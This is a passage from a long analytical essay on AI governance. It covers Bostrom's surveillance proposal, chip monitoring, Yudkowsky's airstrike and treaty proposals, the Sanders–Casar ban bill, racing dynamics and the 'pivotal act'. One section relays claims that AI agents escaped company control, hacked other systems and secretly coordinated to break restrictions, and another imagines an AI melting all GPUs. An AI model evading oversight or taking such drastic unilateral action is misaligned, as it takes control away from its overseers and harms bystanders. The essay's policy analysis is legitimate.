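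The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People have many different motives, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

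He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold, which is far short of extinction, because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. So the argument doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers of future people in his earlier work.

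Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers call for watching people?

He divides vulnerabilities into four types and gives an example of each. The last column of the table summarises what his discussion implies about surveillance of individuals.

| Example | How devastation comes about | Would watching individuals help? |
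|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can destroy a city, and a few people want to | Yes, if it is nearly perfect |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Doubtful, and it could make things worse |
| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people profit from small harms that add up | Usually unnecessary |
| Surprising strangelets | Scientists run an experiment without knowing that it is fatal | No |

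(Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of themselves.)

The case for universal surveillance rests on technologies like easy nukes, which are cheap, widely available and enormously destructive. Bostrom's main real-world candidate is synthetic biology, which might one day let a single person create a plague.

He puts AI in a different category. He lists it among technologies that might make a first strike attractive to states, and a note describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He classes that race with the safe first strike because in both, powerful actors have an incentive to do something terribly dangerous. Surveillance of private citizens wouldn't remove that incentive. He thinks it could even make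 such conflicts worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with tight control over their own people. He recommends stronger global governance for this kind of danger. By his own classification, then, a race to superintelligence provides almost no support for universal surveillance.

AI could still come to resemble easy nukes. An AI system might teach an amateur to make a pathogen, or superintelligence might become so cheap to build that a small group could do it. Neither is far-fetched, but each is a further claim that needs defending.

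### Four ways to make the world safe

Bostrom considers four remedies and finds the first two weak. The first is to restrict technology. Stopping it altogether would require ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He is more open to holding back particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective ones. But if attack remains easier than defence, he thinks this only delays the danger.

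Another remedy is to change what people want. This might help with a safe first strike, where making a few governments more peaceful would be enough. It does little against easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

The reasoning behind that figure is sound, although the figure looks surprisingly low. Nobody knows in advance how many people a new weapon would let one person kill, anywhere from a million to everyone alive. Suppose each power of ten in that range is about equally likely. If there are half as many attackers, each needs a weapon twice as deadly to do the same total damage. Halving the number of attackers therefore saves civilisation only if the weapon's power falls within one particular doubling, which covers about 8 percent of the range.

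The remaining remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to compel states to cooperate. He thinks the two together would make most vulnerabilities survivable.

This conclusion depends heavily on a definition. The hypothesis concerns only technologies that will almost certainly devastate a civilisation that lacks these powers, so an engineered plague that vaccines and air filters could stop wouldn't count. Once someone grants that a black ball of the right type exists, the need for extraordinary policing follows almost automatically. The image of the urn can't settle the hard question of whether one exists.

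### Freedom tags

A panopticon is a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate. In Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts. Both people and machines monitor the officers. Wearers may remove the tag only in places where other sensors can see them. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional, to remind readers of all the ways the system could be used.

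He says that such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, but he doesn't estimate what it would cost today. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that price comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than 1 percent of world output at market exchange rates and slightly less after adjusting for price differences between countries. The world spent nearly twice as much on its armed forces that year, so money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

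He concedes serious dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become cautious and dull. If a bad ideology captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative. But he discusses these dangers only briefly because he considers them already well known.

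Nick Bostrom argues that a universal surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas the warning of a threat could be as short as a few hours. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate.

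### A recommendation or a thought experiment?

Cremer and Kemp describe extreme policing and widespread surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution". They point to the "Policy Implications" box at the start of his article, where he writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions like easy nukes. In some scenarios, he adds, the system would have to be in place before the invention appears. They also cite a version he published for general readers in 2021. In it, he says that anyone in a position to influence preventive policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Other critics complain that turnkey totalitarianism became the centrepiece of his public interviews, including those with TED and the podcaster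 Sam Harris.

His defenders reply that the claim depends on a hypothesis he doesn't assert. It also assumes that we want protection against every possible black ball, when protection against the most likely ones might be enough. He says he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts in favour of something but other reasons may outweigh it. He suggests starting with modest steps, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work with them.

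The defence is a correct reading of the article. Cremer and Kemp are also clearly wrong to say that he dismisses stopping certain technologies as unrealistic and ruinously expensive. He said that about stopping all technology, and went on to recommend holding some of it back.

The critics have a stronger case about presentation. The box mentions gentler measures that would give partial protection, but none of the dangers he concedes later. An official who read only the box would learn that general safety requires watching everyone, but not that doing so might lead to permanent tyranny. That omission is a fault in an article written for a policy journal, but it isn't the same as advocating a police state.

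### Would it work, and who would run it?

Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The telephone programme that followed September 11 supports their claim. But this evidence has little bearing on freedom tags, because a camera worn around the neck might show somebody assembling a weapon, which a record of phone calls can't.

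A bigger problem is that the tags would have to work almost perfectly against the deadliest inventions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. That is at least 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99.9 percent of them, a far better record than any police force in history, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a plague that kills billions.

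The system would also catch innocent people. Bostrom predicts, without recommending it, that after the loss of a few great cities, a frightened public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Cremer and Kemp also object that those who make catastrophic technologies often control surveillance too, such as powerful states and enormous technology firms. This objection is weak against using tags to prevent easy nukes, where the danger comes from ordinary people anywhere, but very strong for AI. The few companies and governments that lead AI development are also best placed to build a system that analyses billions of video feeds, so the public would be asking them to guard against their own actions. And if the danger is a misaligned AI, it would be reckless to give an AI system a view of every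 room and influence over where the police go.

Brewer (2022) gives the most systematic assessment in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*. She starts with the best case, in which well-meaning people run a highly effective worldwide system with democratic consent. She argues that even then, people would think less freely and be less willing to seem odd, trust between people might erode, and humanity would depend too much on a single line of defence.

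She then drops the favourable assumptions one at a time. If bad people are in charge, lasting tyranny becomes more likely, and anyone who wants to do harm has a reason to seek a job in the surveillance service. If the system works badly, people may wrongly feel safe and relax their other precautions. If some countries refuse to join, plotters can go there. Bostrom anticipated this last problem. He compares a state that refuses on grounds of personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates, and he wants global governance that could make such a state comply.

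Brewer concludes that universal surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand. She gives no numbers, and a loss of eccentricity could hardly outweigh a billion deaths. So the main question is again how a lower risk of catastrophe compares with a higher risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes a less intrusive programme. He admires the original article and says he is adding to it rather than attacking it, but he thinks it treats invention as too random. A good car mechanic doesn't need to monitor every part of an engine, because he knows how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. Researchers could similarly map which technologies lead to which others, identify the black balls, and avoid developing them.

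Ćirković knows that technology is much harder to predict than engine trouble, but he thinks sceptics have often been too quick to call such problems impossible. A more awkward difficulty is that a good way to identify which technologies are black balls would be very useful to anyone looking for one. Bostrom says in a note that assessing risks can itself create dangerous information.

Ćirković also wants to reduce the number of people who would destroy civilisation. He names his theory after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism produces many such people, so surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism could create more of the enemies it was meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, and he calls for research to test it. If he is right,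 and oppression raised the number of potential destroyers from 8,000 to 80,000, a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would let through 80 instead of eight.

He doesn't rule out the panopticon altogether. He allows that in a sufficiently unlucky world something like it might be necessary.

### Watching chips instead of people

The main proposals for monitoring AI today follow the principle in the title of a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, "Surveil things, not people". Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Governments could keep a register of chip owners, require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and make developers report very large training runs.

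Some of this has already been law. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. One of the best AI chips of 2023 would have needed roughly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations by itself, so a rule like Biden's affects a small number of companies and does not affect people using home computers.

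Chip monitoring also suits the danger better than freedom tags do. It covers the companies that might build superintelligence, and it could help states verify an agreement with one another, which Bostrom recommends for a race. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so monitors may never notice someone who steals a model or downloads a published one.

### Must it expand?

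Critics fear that monitoring chips will lead to monitoring people, and they have a good technical reason. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train, and better methods and hardware halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, and after 17 years just one. To keep catching the same system, monitors would have to extend their checks from data centres to offices and then homes. By then AI would be more like easy nukes, and Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance would begin to apply.

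*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the report that Thiel attacked, acknowledges that the approach depends heavily on facts that could change. It recommends using the large, monitored clusters to protect society against what people may later do with small, unmonitored ones. The companies with the most chips will usually reach a dangerous capability first, which could give everyone else a few years to repair vulnerable software or prepare vaccines. This is a good plan if defences are possible. If they aren't, governments will eventually have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and living with the danger.

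But someone would have to make that choice, and the law can make it harder to make unintentionally. A rule that applies above a fixed number of operations will cover more people as chips improve, whereas a rule that applies only to the world's 20 largest clusters will never reach a home computer, though it will gradually stop covering systems that were once dangerous. Nuclear inspectors have tracked uranium for decades without searching people's homes, partly because bomb fuel is still very hard to make, which may not be true of AI.

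The telephone programme is a more worrying precedent, since it grew out of a law that seemed much narrower. But the phone companies already held the call records, so the agency needed only permission to take them. A register of chips contains no comparable records. Monitoring cloud customers is riskier. Counting the operations a customer buys reveals little, but inspecting the customer's data could expose trade secrets or medical records. Encryption may reduce this risk. Brewer describes a method that lets the police identify a phone that was near several crime scenes without seeing the numbers of the other phones. A similar method might let an inspector check the size of a training run without reading the data.

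*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that governments use privacy-preserving methods, attach legal safeguards to every control, and periodically review which technologies they control. It also recommends excluding consumer hardware "as far as possible", a qualification that leaves room for the expansion critics fear.

Its warning about the concentration of power deserves as much attention as privacy. A government that decides who may use large clusters can deny them to its opponents without watching anybody at home. If AI becomes essential to business and politics, that power alone could support a tyranny. Requiring developers to report large training runs is much safer in this respect than requiring them to get permission.

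Thiel's charge of totalitarianism is part of a larger theory, which *EA as Antichrist* summarises for the effective altruism movement, a major funder of work on existential risk. Thiel expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and he sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. These beliefs give him a reason to resist even mild limits on AI, but they don't show that a register of chips would lead to a global state.

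Governments are also getting better at surveillance without any such register. Police forces and intelligence agencies already buy software that combines records about individuals, some of it from Palantir, which Thiel co-founded. A person who fears totalitarianism has more reason to worry about that software than about a count of the chips in a data centre.

### Does the argument need fear?

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on fear. A calm reader can examine its premises, and can reject freedom tags as a response to AI simply because the tags wouldn't stop a company or government from building superintelligence. If a cheap doomsday weapon did appear, the case for drastic surveillance would be much stronger, and the urgency might warrant accepting some of it.

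Fear could distort judgment if it led someone to extend the argument for universal surveillance from plagues to AI just because both might kill everyone, without asking whether surveillance would work against AI. This mistake is plausible, but there is little sign that governments are making it. The rules they have adopted for AI apply to large training runs, and no government has proposed freedom tags to prevent superintelligence.

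Bostrom thinks a sufficiently obvious danger could scare states into a crash programme of universal surveillance, and that a careful project begun in calmer times might prevent a worse one. This is a good reason to write the rules for chip monitoring now, while legislators have time to include limits. It is a much weaker reason to build the panopticon, because its designers can't choose who will control it later, when people are frightened. Bostrom quotes a similar warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who feared that such a system might fall to people who would misuse it "through panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgment.

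## Proposals for airstrikes, bans and building first

Bostrom's panopticon would watch everybody so that nobody could secretly build a doomsday weapon. Other proposals target the few companies and countries that could build superintelligence, by making the work a crime or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. Some developers respond to the same fear by hurrying to build the technology before somebody more reckless does.

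Walzer and Mittiga would allow an emergency measure only if it is necessary and goes no further than the danger requires. India's sterilisation campaign and the American telephone programme suggest also asking whether people could undo a drastic measure if it proved a mistake, and whether those who bear its burdens could contest it.

### The airstrike sentence

In March 2023, a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that six months was nowhere near enough. He thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, and that humanity would get only one attempt because a failure would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power for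 training runs as training methods improved.

He then wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

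A reporter soon raised the article at a White House briefing, and the investor Marc Andreessen described it as a call for violence. Critics shortened the proposal to "bombing datacenters", or even "nuking" them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls both quotations fabricated. He had proposed that states use conventional weapons to protect a ban already in force, and he regards the taboo against using nuclear weapons first as one of the great achievements of the postwar era. He accepted the risk that the country whose data centre the allies destroyed might retaliate with nuclear weapons. His correction is accurate, but he did propose bombing the territory of a nuclear power if necessary.

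Yudkowsky has never withdrawn that proposal, but he conceded in 2023 that arms treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He also deleted a Twitter reply to someone who had asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent the creation of human-level AI. He had answered that enough should survive to form a viable breeding population with a food supply. By that standard, almost 8 billion deaths would be acceptable. He treated Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars as if it settled what people may do, which is the step Torres warned about.

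People who already feared AI disagreed about the TIME article. One reader wrote that they had broken down in tears and wanted everything shut down. Another, who was also frightened of AI, thought that bombing Chinese data centres would kill everyone sooner and more surely than AI would. A third thought Yudkowsky had only said openly what any government would do if it believed AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. We can't tell from a few comments how common each reaction was, but people could clearly share the fear without supporting the remedy.

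### How states enforce arms treaties

Yudkowsky's defenders say that every law ultimately rests on force, and that force under a known law differs from a private attack. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50 percent, debated this with John Alioto, an AI engineer. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira says the airstrike would happen only if a country failed to comply, and he thinks any strictly enforced treaty includes a possibility like this. Alioto objects that the TIME article makes no exception for allies or countries that never signed, that people work in data centres, and that the rule would apply even to a data centre underneath the Kremlin.

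Alioto reads the article more accurately than Shapira, who describes the target as a country that has violated a treaty, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about a country outside the agreement. But when Shapira asks whether the policy would be right if the danger were real, Alioto is less convincing. He answers that he is no expert on military matters and that anything follows from a false premise. He thus avoids the hard case, in which the danger is real and the response might still be wrong.

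Existing arms treaties are enforced more slowly and less reliably than Yudkowsky's would be. Inspectors who find a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty report it to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The usual penalty is economic. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and other countries imposed sanctions. By the estimate Yudkowsky uses, it now has about 50 nuclear weapons. The world has survived that failure, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it could not survive a similar failure to enforce a ban on building it. That is the best reason to want stricter enforcement than any arms treaty has had.

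States have bombed nuclear facilities, though not through the treaty's procedures. Yudkowsky cites Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued, from Iraqi sources, that it pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret weapons programme that was larger and more determined than the one before. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors. Because chips don't give off radiation, a government that hid its AI programme after an airstrike might be even harder to catch than one hiding a nuclear programme.

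In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks other countries should warn North Korea that the United States and China are terrified, and destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if it isn't shut down. He doesn't expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for its leaders. He is probably right, but the people of Seoul would suffer if he were wrong, and Walzer thought that leaders aren't allowed to be optimistic on other people's behalf.

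Yudkowsky has a good argument for announcing such a threat in advance. Wars can start because one government misjudges what another will fight over, and he gives Hitler's misreading of Britain's promise to defend Poland as a possible example. Announcing the threat also lets people criticise it before anyone carries it out.

### How much nuclear risk?

Climate scientists have estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5 billion people, including deaths from famine. If an airstrike on a rogue data centre has a 1 percent chance of starting such a war, it kills 50 million people in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million in expectation, so the strike has to cut that risk by more than about 0.6 points to save more people than it kills. If the chance of war is 10 percent, it has to cut the risk by more than about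 6 points.

Someone who is almost certain the data centre would kill everyone will accept either gamble. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10 percent, and thinks many developers contribute to it, might accept the first but probably not the second. So two people can disagree completely about the airstrike just because they estimate the danger differently, without fear distorting either one's judgment.

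The calculation holds only if the data centre is what the attackers think it is. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on intelligence agencies to identify the target, and in 2003 mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons helped lead the United States and Britain to invade Iraq. An attack on a harmless building would carry the risk of war without reducing the risk of extinction. If the agencies were wrong half the time, a correct strike would have to do twice as much good to justify the policy.

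The proposal also depends on a treaty that doesn't exist. No group of great powers has agreed to a ban, so no country can breach one, and governments that haven't tried to negotiate can't claim that bombing is necessary. If they did agree on a ban and a country defied it, a single conventional strike on a data centre would be a limited measure, and the owners could rebuild. But the deaths of people working there would be irreversible, as would a nuclear war if the strike led to one. The TIME article also doesn't mention anyone the accused country could appeal to before it was bombed.

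### What would become a crime

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would put all the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely.

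The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would apply within the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause work on less powerful but still advanced ones until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

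| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must keep it at a monitored site | Nobody may possess a system with a "precursor" trait |
| Training | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations, monitored from 10²² | Paused from 10²⁵ operations; companies later need a federal charter |
| Research | Illegal if it advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade monitoring | Illegal to develop or fund a system with a "precursor" trait |
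| Running models | Existing models may continue | Illegal for superintelligence or a system with a "precursor" trait, even inside a company |
| Penalties | National law for individuals; sanctions, sabotage or military force against states | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |

The treaty's limit on training is strict, as OpenAI probably used about 20 times as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The limit on hardware would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The limit on research would restrict ordinary freedoms the most, because a mathematician could break the law by working out a better training method on a blackboard. The American law on nuclear secrets is similarly broad. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs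 work, but dropped the case after another publication printed much the same information. AI research that requires only an idea and a rented computer is harder to ban than research that requires a reactor.

The draft treaty addresses some of the objections to the TIME article. It makes force a last resort, normally after measures such as trade sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Attackers would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once inspectors had verified that the threat was gone. But the draft still permits attacks on countries that never signed the treaty or that leave it, and attackers wouldn't have to wait for the Security Council's consent.

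### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill's widest provision covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill defines a "precursor" trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system needs only one for the ban to apply. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have now. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

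Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do and not for any harm they have done. This objection is weak, since the law also forbids people to keep plague bacteria at home, and rightly does so before anyone is infected. The objection that the bill is vague is much stronger. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence, so people could break this law without knowing it, which is unlikely with a ban on plague bacteria. Read literally, the ban on possession would cover a graduate student who downloads a published model that happens to be good at hacking. She would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge her, and they would have a great deal of choice about whom to punish.

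*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill, also defined superintelligence more broadly than the introduced text does. It included systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A capable existing model might have met that definition. The introduced text requires a system to do better than people in most domains. Whatever prompted the change, ordinary lawmaking allows this kind of correction, while an emergency decree often doesn't.

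The sponsors make a serious case. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one episode, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck. The sponsors add that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back up those promises.

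Some employees of AI companies agree with them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

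These incidents are good evidence that the companies can't reliably control their present systems. They support a regulator with real powers and, quite possibly, a pause, but they don't show that a ban should be permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes the same distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thinks that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. A future Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but only a ban that expired unless renewed would require legislators to look at the evidence again.

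The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the whole idea, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). If a pause delays a cancer drug by five years, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Those deaths matter, but they have to be weighed against the risk of extinction, and a general statement about the benefits of AI doesn't do this. An AI system that only designs drugs might also remain legal if it had none of the listed traits and its developer used too little computing power to trigger the pause.

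Other countries are the more difficult problem. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls telling supporters of a proposed national halt to new data centres that superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added a provision against exporting chips to countries without similar rules. The Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. If those efforts failed, the ban might delay the danger without preventing it, and the first superintelligence might come from a country with weaker safeguards.

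The companies that the bill would restrain can lobby against it, and it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it passed, a defendant could argue in court that "could lead to" is too vague to enforce. The penalty for companies would be harder to reverse. The sponsors call it the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

A much narrower bill could achieve most of the same purpose. It could define each dangerous ability by a published test, punish only developers above a certain size, and make the ban on superintelligence expire unless Congress renewed it. Casar himself has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thinks the narrower bill might win some Republican votes. In Reason's view he still has to explain what that process is, because the present bill uses the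 term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

### Amodei's narrower plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. His November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed a much smaller set of limits that would apply only to companies at the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. Once a company had trained a much stronger model, it would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one.

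No graduate student would risk prison under this plan, and each waiting period would end automatically. The power to block training needs more care, because a government could use it against a company whose politics it disliked. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge would reduce that danger.

It is harder to say whether the plan is strong enough. Ninety days would be plenty of time to discover an ordinary flaw, but perhaps not to learn whether a model much better than its makers at AI research was hiding something. If the most frightened insiders are right, proposing a plan this mild would be complacent. The plan would also let Amodei's company stay in business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use rules to protect themselves from competitors. His accusation is a reason to check who would bear the costs,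 but it isn't evidence about whether the rules would work.

### Building it first

Fear of AI has also led people to build it. If somebody will create superintelligence regardless, it seems better for a careful developer to get there before a careless one. A person worried about AI may therefore conclude that the responsible thing is to start an AI company.

This reasoning helped create several of the leading AI companies. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 some senior OpenAI staff who disagreed with its direction left to found Anthropic, which said it would put safety first. In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and by July he had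 announced another AI company, xAI. Money, ambition and curiosity surely mattered too, but each new company gave people at the others one more rival to fear.

Joining the race to build superintelligence reduces the risk of catastrophe only if a careful company has a good enough chance of winning and competition doesn't make companies hurry too much. Suppose a reckless company, left alone, will build superintelligence with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful company could do it with a 10 percent chance, and would have an even chance of winning the race. If neither company hurried, joining would lower the overall risk to 20 percent and might seem like a duty. But competition makes both companies hurry. If that raises the careful company's risk to 20 percent and the reckless company's to 40, the overall risk is 30 percent again. With slightly more hurry, or a slightly worse chance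 of winning, the careful company increases the risk by joining.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The founders and employees who have to estimate them have a large stake in the answer, and most founders think they are the careful ones.

Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a related problem called the *unilateralist's curse*. When many well-meaning people can each do something harmful alone, one of them tends to do it, because only the most optimistic has to think it's a good idea. Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging its own model to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 67 percent. A sixth, equally careful company would raise that chance to 74 percent.

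A race can also continue after the reason for it has gone. The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience once that became clear. Others had further motives by then, including the war with Japan.

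### The pivotal act

Building powerful AI first wouldn't be enough, since a careless company might build an unsafe system a few months later. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI therefore discussed a *pivotal act*, a drastic step that one actor could take with powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" gives the example of a system that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offered it as a rough measure of how much power a pivotal act would require, and said it was not his actual plan.

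A pivotal act is the hardest of these proposals to defend. Destroying every advanced chip would damage hospitals and research institutes along with AI companies, in countries that had done nothing wrong. Nobody outside the company would have agreed to it, and no government could stop it or appeal against it. Whoever controlled an AI that could do this could also do much else with it, so preventing extinction this way could easily lead to permanent tyranny. If the company were wrong to think its own AI was safe, the plan would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

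The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Companies and governments that suspect a rival of planning to shut them down by force have strong reasons to hurry, hide their work or strike first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the rival's projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. If they are right, an attempt to build first could lead to the airstrikes that Yudkowsky described, but without a treaty setting out when they were allowed.

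A careful company could use a lead in milder ways, such as doing safety research, helping others repair vulnerable software, or showing governments convincing evidence of the danger. None of these requires control over anyone else, though they might not stop a determined rival.

### The charge against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Hendrycks directs, organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI development to go faster. People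 with such different views can't all have signed out of fear of extinction, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about AI.

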